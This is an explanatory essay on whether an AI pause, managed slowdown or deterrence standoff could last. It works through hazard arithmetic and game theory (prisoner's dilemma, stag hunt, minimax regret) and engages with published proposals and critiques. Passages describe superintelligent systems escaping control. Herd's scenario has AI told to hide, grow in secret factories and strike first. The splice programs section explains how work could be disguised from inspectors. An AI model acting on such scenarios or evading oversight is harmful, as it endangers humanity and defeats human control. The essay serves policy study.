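# Whether intermediate states on the path to advanced AI can last

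## What intermediate states are and what it means for one to last

An intermediate state, in planning for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), is a condition of the world that a plan aims for as a step toward a later arrangement. The best-known example is a worldwide pause in building more capable AI systems. Others include slower development under inspection and a standoff in which rival governments hold each other back with threats. Most people who propose such states fear that companies or governments will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. An intermediate state would give people time to learn how. The proposers disagree with their critics and with each other about how long such a state would last, and therefore how much time it would give.

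The choice between plans for advanced AI depends in large part on whether an intermediate state would last, as two recent proposals show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous AI research until development can go ahead without risks such as human extinction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the same two governments slow AI down without stopping it for good, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* also sketches a full halt and treats it as a serious option. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes its advice to lean towards the halt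 if you think a US-China deal would be stable and early scaling would add little to safety, and towards the managed slowdown if you think the reverse.

### Steps and destinations

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, lists many candidate intermediate states in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He calls them waystations and contrasts them with two acceptable endings. In "victory", humanity avoids losing control of AI and still gets the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", it avoids losing control but gives up some of those benefits.

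Carlsmith's list of intermediate states includes a global pause. It also includes automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems short of superintelligence that would do much of the work of alignment, or making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. Another entry is enhanced human labour, for instance whole brain emulation, which means reproducing the working structure of a human brain in a computer so that it thinks with human motives at machine speed. Carlsmith also lists a regime in which states restrain one another by sabotaging each other's AI projects, or threatening to, and a moratorium on particular kinds of AI, such as autonomous general agents, but not on tool-like systems.

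A pause, a moratorium or a sabotage standoff needs continual upkeep, unlike a method of brain emulation, which nobody has to maintain once engineers have it working. Inspectors must keep inspecting, and governments must keep preferring the deal to its alternatives. Whether an intermediate state can last is therefore mainly a question about restraint, meaning any arrangement that keeps AI development below what developers could otherwise build. The question matters indirectly for other intermediate states, because some would take so long to build that only restraint leaves time for them. Carlsmith makes this point about brain emulation, and as he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a global pause followed by enhanced humans.

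He adds that every waystation leaves open where to go next. A government that wins a global pause still has to plan how to get from the pause to one of the two endings, and a good waystation makes clear why getting there has become much easier. A pause fails this test, however long it lasts, if nobody uses it for research.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for AI governance, sets a much stricter standard for an end state. Existential risk from AI, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster, must be negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. As a rough measure, the group wants an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Humanity must also keep its options open, which rules out a secure tyranny. The group thinks nuclear deterrence fails this standard because it protects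 the world only as long as the nuclear powers act rationally.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that the same state can be the endgame of one strategy and a waypoint in another. For example, some people want a permanent moratorium, while others want one only until safety research catches up. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that his own endpoint is a kind of waystation, because he plans only as far as safe access to the benefits of a minimal superintelligence.

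### A ball on uneven ground

A state of the world is an attractor if the world returns to it after a disturbance and nearby states move towards it, as a ball in a deep hollow rolls back to the bottom from anywhere on the sides. A state is metastable if it survives small disturbances but not large ones, like a ball in a shallow hollow that a hard kick would send over the rim. Slow changes can also weaken a metastable state until a small disturbance ends it, as rain might wear down the rim until a gentle push is enough. A state is unstable if the world leaves it as soon as nothing holds it there, like a ball on an open slope.

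A small disturbance to an AI pause might be a disputed inspection, and a large one might be a war or a change of government in a leading country. A pause also weakens gradually, mostly for technical reasons. Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so a group that wants to break the pause needs fewer resources each year. Smaller disturbances can then end the pause, even though no one decided to weaken it.

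In *Stages of Survival*, Mowshowitz describes a case of this sort. Suppose a few companies hold models that someone could turn into artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) with enough further engineering, and strict controls keep these models locked up. Mowshowitz calls the situation highly unstable because the conversion gets easier over time and many people will want to attempt it. But controls that hold at first and weaken later still make the situation stable for a while. They could prolong it by several years, which matters to someone who needs only that long.

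A stable state isn't necessarily a good one. Mowshowitz asks whether each stage is an equilibrium and whether it is a catastrophe, and wants one that is an equilibrium but not a catastrophe. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori points out that a race between countries may settle down, because at some level of danger even the least careful competitor will refuse to cut another corner. But Amadori sees no reason to think that this stopping point is reasonable.

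*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* borrows the term "absorbing state" for a condition that is permanent once anyone enters it, such as one actor gaining lasting control over everybody else by reaching superintelligence first. A fragile intermediate state is much more worrying if it could collapse into an absorbing state than if people could restore it and try again.

### Leaving by advance and leaving by collapse

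An intermediate state should end eventually, so its ending is not in itself good or bad. Carlsmith gives a simple model for distinguishing good endings from bad ones. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. Safety research widens the range, risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the edge of the range lie, and restraint keeps the frontier inside the range. A safe advance happens when the range has grown to cover the next step and developers then take it. A collapse happens when restraint fails before then and the frontier passes the edge of the range.

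A mistaken advance is also possible. Everyone follows the rules, but the inspectors approve the next system based on an evaluation that turns out to be wrong. This looks like a safe advance at the time but has the consequences of a collapse.

Some plans require a separate decision to end the intermediate state. Somebody has to call off a full pause, for example, which gives the parties one more thing to disagree about. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* says a slowdown has the advantage that nobody has to judge when to stop, because it runs until superintelligence arrives. The AI Futures Project similarly holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

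An intermediate state lasts long enough if it continues until the work it protects is finished, and the time that work takes varies enormously. *AI 2040* allots about ten years to the delay. Plans that rely on making humans smarter may need far longer. In the comments on the scenario's announcement, one of its writers considered raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, which would make the average person as intelligent as someone who is about one in 700 today. The writer called this almost impossible in less than thirty years.

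### How the odds run down

The hazard of an intermediate state is the chance per year that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. Take collapse as the only way of ending, and suppose that the hazard never changes. The chance that the state still stands after T years is then

S(T) = exp(−hazard × T)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula works like compound interest in reverse: each year takes away the same fraction of whatever chance remained.

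If the hazard is 5% a year (an illustration, not an estimate), hazard × T is 0.5 after 10 years. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, the state has about a 61% chance of lasting the decade that *AI 2040* calls for. After 30 years, the product is 1.5 and the chance falls to about 22%. A plan that needs 30 years would therefore usually fail, even though many governments would find a 5% yearly risk tolerable.

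A growing hazard lowers the chance of survival much more. If the hazard starts at 5% a year and rises by one percentage point each year, the cumulative hazard after T years is 0.05T + 0.005T², instead of the simple product of rate and time. That is 1.0 after 10 years and 6.0 after 30, which gives survival chances of about 37% and 0.2%. If the hazard instead starts at 5% and halves every five years, the cumulative hazard levels off near 0.36 and the chance of survival near 70%.

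| Hazard (illustrative figures) | Still standing after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5% a year | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Starts at 5%, rises by one point a year | 37% | 0.2% | practically zero |
| Starts at 5%, halves every five years | 76% | 70% | 70% |

The constant hazard corresponds to a hollow of fixed depth under a steady run of random kicks. The rising hazard corresponds to a hollow whose rim is crumbling, and the falling hazard to one that deepens with age, which could happen if inspectors gained experience and governments grew used to the arrangement. All three look much alike in the first year or two, so an observer could learn little from early success about which hazard applied.

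Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* applies the same arithmetic to catastrophe. A constant 1% chance a year comes to about 63% over a century. The essay concludes that a lasting plan should keep reducing the yearly risk, not just hold it low, though a less durable arrangement may come first to allow time for a durable one. A commenter replied that a constant rate would be enough if it were so low that failures came millions of years apart. The essay's writer accepted this but doubted that reaching a low rate was most of the challenge. Nuclear risk may have been acceptable at some point after the Soviet Union collapsed, provided it kept declining, but it did not keep declining.

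The two standards differ by a factor of fifty. Under a constant hazard, the expected lifetime is one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 5% a year gives an expected lifetime of 20 years, while an expected lifetime of 1,000 years requires a hazard of 0.1% a year.

Hazards from separate causes add up. If secret cheating has a hazard of 2% a year, open withdrawal another 2% and the spread of cheap AI capability 1%, again purely for illustration, the total is 5% a year. Inspection that removed all secret cheating would then raise the thirty-year survival chance from 22% to 41%, if the other two hazards stayed the same. But the hazard of open withdrawal might rise, because a government that can no longer cheat in secret may decide to withdraw openly.

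Estimates of how long a real proposal would last are rare. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by the commentator Dave Friedman, reports that the scenario's own analysis gives its agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is a hazard of about 6.5% a year, which gives the agreement a 14% chance of reaching thirty years intact. The 48% figure is a judgement, since nobody has ever run such an agreement, and history offers only loose checks on it. The scenario's writers cite the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arms and, by their account, collapsed after thirty years. But an arrangement would last that long about one time in five with a yearly hazard of 5%, and more than half the time with a hazard of 2%, so a single case cannot show which hazard is right.

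Writers take four positions on how long restraint in AI development would last. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that it would unravel, because no side can rule out that a rival is secretly continuing to seek a decisive advantage. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), replies that restraint can sustain itself if each side fears catastrophe enough that, when its rival goes slowly, its best response is to go slowly too. He also defends the more modest hope that a few years of restraint are achievable even if decades are not, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. Others worry that restraint may last too long because it would be tied to a standard of proof that no developer could ever meet.

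## The case that restraint unravels

Many people who expect restraint to unravel fear superintelligence as much as those who propose a pause do. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* gives the fullest version of their argument. It names four conditions that a global pause would have to meet and argues that all four fail: the game between the rivals must go on indefinitely, they must be able to verify each other's compliance, pausing must be rational for each of them, and uncertainty must favour caution.

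In its strongest form, the argument is that some future level of AI capability would give the first state to reach it a permanent lead. A state could get there in secret, and others would notice too late to respond. A government that keeps its promise of restraint therefore risks permanent subordination, which is worse than the sanctions or air strikes it would risk by cheating. Since no government can work out how likely its rivals are to cheat, each guards against the worse outcome by cheating itself. Each also knows that the others reason this way, which gives it a further reason to start early.

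### A threshold that ends the game

Rivals can cooperate without trusting each other if they expect to meet again. According to the folk theorem, when the same players repeat a game, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be stable, provided they care enough about future rounds. A player who cheats gains once, then loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round because the others stop cooperating.

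According to the essay, every proposed pause relies on the threat of punishing cheats in later rounds, as nuclear deterrence did in the Cold War, and superintelligence removes that threat. A cheat could win without total power over everyone if, beyond some level of capability, the leader improved faster than the others could follow, until they capitulated. There would then be no later rounds in which to punish the cheat.

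The author makes the point mathematically in a footnote. Let p(t) be the chance that somebody crosses the threshold in year t. The chance that nobody ever crosses is the product of 1 − p(t) over all years, which stays above zero only if the yearly chances add up to a finite sum. The author expects the yearly chances not to shrink, because computing power is growing and more developers are joining, and infers that somebody will eventually cross. The author also takes the folk theorem to require some chance that the game lasts forever, and concludes that the theorem cannot support a pause.

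Players who know that a game will end some day can still cooperate if another round is likely enough each time. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, use a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats. Each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets x, and the partner loses 3. If the chance of another round is δ after each round, lasting cooperation is worth an average total of 2/(1 − δ) to each player, and it can survive if that is at least x. For x = 4, a 50% chance of another round is enough, and for x = 5, a 60% chance. At those chances, the games last an average of 2 and 2.5 rounds.

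Benoît and Krishna then let the chance of another round fall gradually towards 50%. Cooperation can survive if x is 4, but if x is 5 it collapses from the first round, however slowly the chance falls, because both players foresee a time when cheating will pay. The two games have the same horizon and differ only in how tempting it is to cheat.

The case for unravelling rests on the size of the prize. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 1 to a government, and restraint has a 5% chance of ending each year. Restraint is then worth about 20 in total. Suppose also that a secret attempt to cross the threshold has a 10% chance of success and leaves the government with nothing if it fails. Cheating is the better choice if the prize is worth more than 200. A government that values permanent supremacy at 1,000 would cheat, and would keep its promise only if the yearly chance of restraint ending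 were below 1%. The author makes a version of this point in the essay's footnote, accepting that cooperation can survive the risk of a game ending by accident but noting that here a player would end it on purpose and collect a reward.

The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to doubt that the prize is so large. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or block every missile fired in return. The attacker could never test such a plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random and keep its systems off the network. Even a state with huge economic and military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right,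 the countries that lost the race could still threaten punishment, and the game would continue. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that expects its rival to gain a disarming first strike may act to prevent it, even if such a strike is impossible.

### Crossing in secret

Building a nuclear weapon does not by itself give a state a decisive advantage, and a state that uses one is identified within minutes. Developing superintelligence, by contrast, would be decisive in itself, and a laboratory could do it in secret. Deterrence therefore depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by others. If the lag is longer than the violator needs to secure its lead, it does not have to fear retaliation.

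The essay argues that no monitoring scheme could close this gap with confidence, because general-purpose software allows "splice programs", its term for research projects that look exactly like permitted work until they cross the threshold. The argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the inspectors' observations are if a state is cheating with how probable they are if it is complying. Suppose inspectors start by assuming a 10% chance that a state is cheating. If a secret nuclear programme leaks enough to make each year's observations twice as probable under cheating as under compliance, their estimate rises to 78% after five years. If a secret AI programme leaks nothing, the ratio stays at one and their estimate stays at 10%, however long they look.

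A splice program, however, needs permitted work to hide in. A pause that allowed large training runs for specialised AI would provide plenty of cover, while one that banned all large runs would provide much less, because any such run would be a violation. One commenter on the essay went further and said that verification becomes simple, though painful, if nobody builds very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author agreed that buildings are much easier to check than software, but thought a better method might reach the dangerous threshold on permitted hardware, since that threshold is a level of capability, not an amount of computing power.

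### The regret argument

The author then sets both points aside and argues that pausing would be the wrong choice even if the game continued and inspectors could verify compliance. The argument uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any option would have brought in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

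In the essay, the largest regret of pausing comes from a rival secretly winning a prize that is "astronomically large, but strictly finite". The largest regret of defecting comes from getting caught and suffering sanctions or military strikes. If winning is worth 1,000, getting caught −100 and the present situation 0 (illustrative numbers again), the largest regret is 1,000 for pausing and 100 for defecting, so the rule favours defecting. This would hold even if the chance of winning were one in a million, because the rule counts every outcome that nobody can exclude, however unlikely it is.

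*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a companion essay, justifies ignoring probabilities. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach roughly the same figure given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits bring every model closer to the same answer, but the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, because optimists and pessimists can both explain everything that has happened so far and often interpret new evidence in opposite ways. If an AI model finds many software vulnerabilities, pessimists see evidence that capability is growing faster than control, while optimists see a warning that will prompt governments to act. The essay on pausing extends this reasoning to the chance that a rival is cheating, which is doubtful because people who disagree completely about AI catastrophe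 could still agree on what an undeclared data centre means.

The regret argument is also narrower than its author suggests. The essay calls pausing a "dominated" strategy, which in game theory means one that never does better than some alternative. But pausing does better than defecting whenever the others would catch the defector, so the argument shows at most that a government following minimax regret would defect. It also assumes that nobody can rule out secret defection. The author had supposedly set that problem aside, and inspectors able to verify compliance would remove it.

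The essay may also understate the penalty for getting caught. The author concedes in a footnote that the conclusion is contestable if getting caught means nuclear war. By the essay's own account, rivals who discovered an attempt in time would face permanent subordination if it succeeded, so they would have reason to do almost anything to stop it. A bigger prize for the winner therefore also means a harsher penalty for a defector who gets caught.

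An earlier essay by the same author, *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* (2025), argues that threats of sabotage would not supply such a penalty. It replies to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed a standoff based on such threats. The author objects that nuclear retaliation destroys a country, whereas sabotage only delays or damages a project, and that governments would have to judge for themselves which projects to sabotage. A state might accept that risk for a large enough jackpot. The essay made the jackpot potentially infinite, which guarantees this result because even a tiny chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. The author later called this a mistake and made the jackpot finite in the essay on pausing.

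### When the defector dies too

In the regret argument, superintelligence is a prize, which assumes that the winner controls it. A commenter objected that the AIs might win instead, leaving humanity extinct or permanently powerless. The defector would then lose along with everyone else, so it would have no reason to hurry. On this view, a pause gives people time to improve the odds that any humans win.

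The table below adds this case to the earlier numbers and values extinction at −2,000.

| If a government defects | Payoff of pausing | Payoff of defecting | Regret of pausing | Regret of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wins and stays in control | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Its rivals catch it | 0 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| It loses control and everyone dies | 0 | −2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Defecting now has the larger maximum regret, so the same rule favours pausing. This happens whenever a government fears extinction more than it wants supremacy, and the result again doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. The author can't easily leave this case out, because the author argued in the companion essay that nobody can pin down the probability of an AI catastrophe.

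A government that does use probabilities would compare the average payoff of each option instead. With these payoffs, and ignoring the risk of getting caught, crossing the threshold is worth it only if the chance of losing control is below one in three. A government that puts the chance at 50% should hold back, and one that puts it at 10% should go ahead.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any country that understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. The page points to North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies. Restraint of this kind depends on governments sharing that belief about superintelligence. A single powerful government that puts the risk at 5% could end a pause that all the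 others wanted to keep.

In reply to the commenter, the pause essay's author said the argument was meant for people who take extinction seriously and accepted that the prize would become a lottery, but thought this made a pause harder to defend. Outsiders still could not tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or for a secret attempt to build superintelligence. Evidence about safety might be so ambiguous that a pause would only prolong the disagreement over whether it was working. The author worried most that a pause would select for recklessness, because the actors most willing to break it would be those least concerned with safety. This last point is the strongest, though in making it the author concedes that a cautious government may prefer to pause. It also means that the stability of a pause depends on the least cautious government able to break it.

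### A temptation that grows

The essay's final argument is that a government that has started to cheat has more and more reason to continue, because each bit of secret progress reduces the distance that remains. The other governments know this, and become surer every year that somebody has started. If everyone expects cheating near the threshold, there is no future cooperation to protect in the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement unravels back to the present.

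This is a form of backward induction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains for games of known length. Players who know which round is the last will cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They will then cheat in the round before, since cooperating there earns them nothing later, and so on back to the start. But the proof requires each player to be certain that the others are rational, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. Players must also keep expecting the other side to cheat, even after a long run of cooperation. In practice, people playing long games of known length behave much as they do when the length is unknown, except in the last few rounds.

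Small changes to the assumptions can make cooperation possible in theory too. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the weight of the future, for instance the chance of another round, falls towards zero. They found that in an important class of these games, players can still do better than constant cheating if the decline meets a certain condition.

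No government knows how far away the threshold is or can be sure what the others believe about it, so a pause need not collapse on its first day. It is more likely to fail late, when some government thinks the threshold is close, just as cooperation in the experiments fails near the end. The argument is more convincing as a reason to expect the risk of collapse to rise over time than as a proof that a pause is impossible.

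The commenter who stressed extinction acknowledged that successful safety research could also increase the danger. In the example above, a government holds back while it puts the chance of losing control at 50%. If ten years of research lowered that to 10%, the same government would want to cross first. The research would have removed the fear that sustained the pause, while many people would still consider a 10% chance of extinction far too high. The commenter concluded that ending a pause safely is a separate coordination problem.

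The essay tentatively proposes one remedy, which is for American and Chinese firms to develop AI jointly. Neither country could then cross the threshold alone, and neither would have to fear the other winning in secret.

### Several superintelligences at once

Restraint might also have to hold after people have built superintelligence and learned to control it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) starts from AI systems that reliably follow their owners' orders. Unless the first owner stops others from building their own, these systems spread, and each can improve itself. Sooner or later somebody tells one to hide, grow more capable in secret factories and strike first. Herd, an alignment researcher, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with more players joining all the time.

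After a discussion with readers, Herd concluded that humanity could probably survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". His nearest precedent is nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with only nine nuclear powers. The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. If each had an independent 0.5% chance per year of launching an attack, the chance of twenty years without one would be about 61% with five owners and less than 1% with fifty.

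One reader thought Herd had contradicted himself by saying that the first owner of a superintelligence would find it hard to stop everyone else, but also that the first to attack would probably win. The reader argued that if a first strike works, it can also prevent further superintelligences. Herd answered that such a strike could succeed and still be bloody, so decent people would put it off while someone more ruthless went ahead. He later added that the first groups to control superintelligences would therefore probably try to stop the others before the technology spread, even at great risk.

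Herd's scenario depends on attack beating defence and on attackers being able to prepare cheaply or without notice. If defenders could find hidden factories, perhaps through surveillance run by a coalition of AI systems, a small group of owners might last much longer. Herd discusses such surveillance but dislikes it unless someone finds a way to preserve privacy. He hopes the first governments to hold such systems will be frightened enough to declare a moratorium, enforce it with their AI and share the benefits widely. They would then use the time to build a superintelligence that acts on good values instead of orders.

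### The danger of a long wait

The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the danger arising earlier, in the years before advanced AI arrives. In her chapter in the same collection as Fearon's, she argues that states go to war by mistake when they are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, intentions and red lines. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. A state that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assumes the worst and responds in kind, and may come to think that striking soon is better than waiting.

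Kreps's historical example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AI to be harder for rivals to assess than nuclear arms, because progress is found in private data, code and computer clusters rather than in missiles they can count. Companies may also have different timetables from their governments, which adds to the confusion. She therefore prefers a fast and fairly open advance to a long period of ambiguity. Once advanced AI exists, she suggests, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid some mistakes.

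Kreps writes about a race she expects to take 15 to 30 years, not about an agreed pause. But a pause would lengthen the period she fears, and each extra year would bring another chance of a misread signal. Her case for speed assumes moderate transparency, in which leading governments can observe test results and the scale of training runs. An inspected pause could give them the same information, so her argument counts most against restraint without inspection, such as a standoff in which each side hides its projects to protect them from sabotage. She also admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that conceals it.

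Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection, where he argues that speed is the main danger because it leads developers to cut corners. He writes that companies that once held finished models back for months now often describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks. He also writes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax safeguards if competitors do. Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. In a fast race, this could happen before governments had time to find out whether the belief was true.

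## The case that restraint can sustain itself

A government that fears losing control of superintelligence has a reason to hold back, even without a treaty, as long as its rival does too. People who think restraint can sustain itself rely on this reason, but accept that the same government would rush if it expected its rival to.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

A stag hunt is a more hopeful game than a prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter alone can catch only a rabbit. Each prefers to go after the stag if the other will, and after a rabbit if the other won't. Both outcomes are stable, and which one they get depends on what each expects the other to do.

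Carlsmith argues that AI development can have this structure because catastrophe would be so bad for each side. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise leads the world order. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between those two.

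To turn these risks into payoffs, suppose the country values its own order at 1, a shared order at w, its rival's order at v and extinction at 0, and that a country that rushes always builds first. Rushing is then worth 0.5 whatever the rival does. Holding back is worth 0.9w if the rival also holds back and 0.4v if the rival rushes. Since 0.4v is always below 0.5, the country does better to rush if its rival rushes. If the rival holds back, the country does better to hold back too, provided w is above about 0.56. The table uses w = 0.8 and v = 0.3.

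| Payoff to the country | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| It rushes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The country doesn't know whether its rival will hold back. If it puts the chance at p, holding back is worth 0.72p + 0.12(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 0.5 it gets from rushing once p is above about 63%. The threshold is this high partly because of the assumption that a rush always wins. If two countries that both rush are equally likely to finish first, rushing is worth only 0.31 when the rival also rushes, and the threshold falls to about 46%.

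Restraint of this kind is metastable. Suppose each country is 70% confident in the other. Holding back is then worth 0.54, and both do it. If a hostile speech or an unexplained data centre lowers one country's confidence to 60%, holding back is worth only 0.48 and that country rushes, even though no payoff has changed. A smaller loss of confidence can have the same result, because a country that learns its rival has doubts has reason to doubt the rival in turn. Each side's doubts may then increase the other's until one of them rushes.

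Going back is harder, because racing is stable too. A country that slows down alone while its rival rushes gets 0.12 instead of 0.5, so the two would have to slow down together. Carlsmith therefore warns that governments that assume the other side will defect may cause the race they predict. Credible signals of willingness to cooperate make cooperation more likely.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely doom must be for the race to become a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable. The threshold depends on how bad doom would be compared with how good a safe win would be, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If doom is as bad as a safe win is good, the chance of doom must exceed 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the chance must exceed 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

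Fear of losing the race gives a government no reason to rush against a rival that it is sure will hold back, though it does raise how confident the government needs to be in that rival. In the worked example, lowering the value of the rival's order from 0.3 to zero raises the required confidence only from 63% to 69%. One commenter on the essay thought that leaders might value winning more than this reasoning allows, since superintelligence might save them from ageing and death.

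Some governments would rush even against a rival certain to hold back, so they would not be in a stag hunt. With w at 0.8 and a 10% risk from going slowly, this is true of any government that puts the risk from rushing below 28%. Carlsmith acknowledges that a player who thinks alignment risks aren't real might rush whatever the others do, and might not even want a deal in which everyone slows down. That would be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would at least prefer the deal to both rushing.

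### Restraint out of self-interest

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would then be extremely dangerous.

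One danger is that a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The rival would have no reason to attack if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or was close enough behind to hope to win. But a rival that did not grasp the stakes would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would be nearly impossible to hide, and a race that close would leave no time for safety.

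These assumptions also make loss of control more likely. An advantage could be decisive only if capability jumped too fast for other states to respond, and control methods are least likely to keep up with such a jump. Even a successful project would put the few people controlling it in a position to overpower their own country's institutions. In the United States, that might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

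In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine. They conclude that restraint could hold even if inspection were far from perfect, and that enforcement might hardly be necessary.

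Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. A government that cares only about survival regards losing control and China building superintelligence as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build. The confidence needed for restraint can therefore range from very low to very high, depending on payoffs that nobody has measured.

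The argument is also aimed only at people who share its assumptions. A government that expects superintelligence to bring large profits and only a modest military edge has less to fear from a race, and the paper gives it little reason to stop.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, also appeals to self-interest, since a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its builder too. The essay contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb, which the Manhattan Project's scientists understood well and could test, whereas nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins or predict how a system will behave once it reaches that point.

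The essay summarises a model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), in which two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of finishing first, but if a racing state wins, its system has a 15% chance of escaping control. C is the harm from that catastrophe, on a scale where the benefit of a safe win is 1. The other inputs are the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the contest is.

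For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, the formulas give a stag hunt when C, the harm from a catastrophe, is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses even if the other races. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the range is about 0.8 to 5.9, so restraint becomes possible at a lower C.

A lead can make restraint harder to sustain. When C is 3, two equal states could sustain a pause. But if one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the formulas predict that it pauses and the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

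The model is biased toward pausing in one respect, because even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins with a perfectly safe system. The choice it represents is therefore closer to careful versus careless development than to a moratorium versus a race. A real halt would also delay the benefits. The essay concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent a moratorium even if both sides would prefer one.

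Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a less hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose whether to speed up by spending less on managing risk. They tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still speed up. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will certainly build artificial general intelligence, so it leaves out the possibility that makes restraint most attractive, that nobody builds it.

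*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and describes a "suicide region", in which countries expect a race to leave them worse off but race anyway because leading is still better than following. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. But leading is also better than following in Carlsmith's example, at 0.5 against 0.12, and mutual restraint is still stable. A pause in a stag hunt can work without changing the payoffs if it convinces each side that the other will keep to it.

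### Recovering from small lapses

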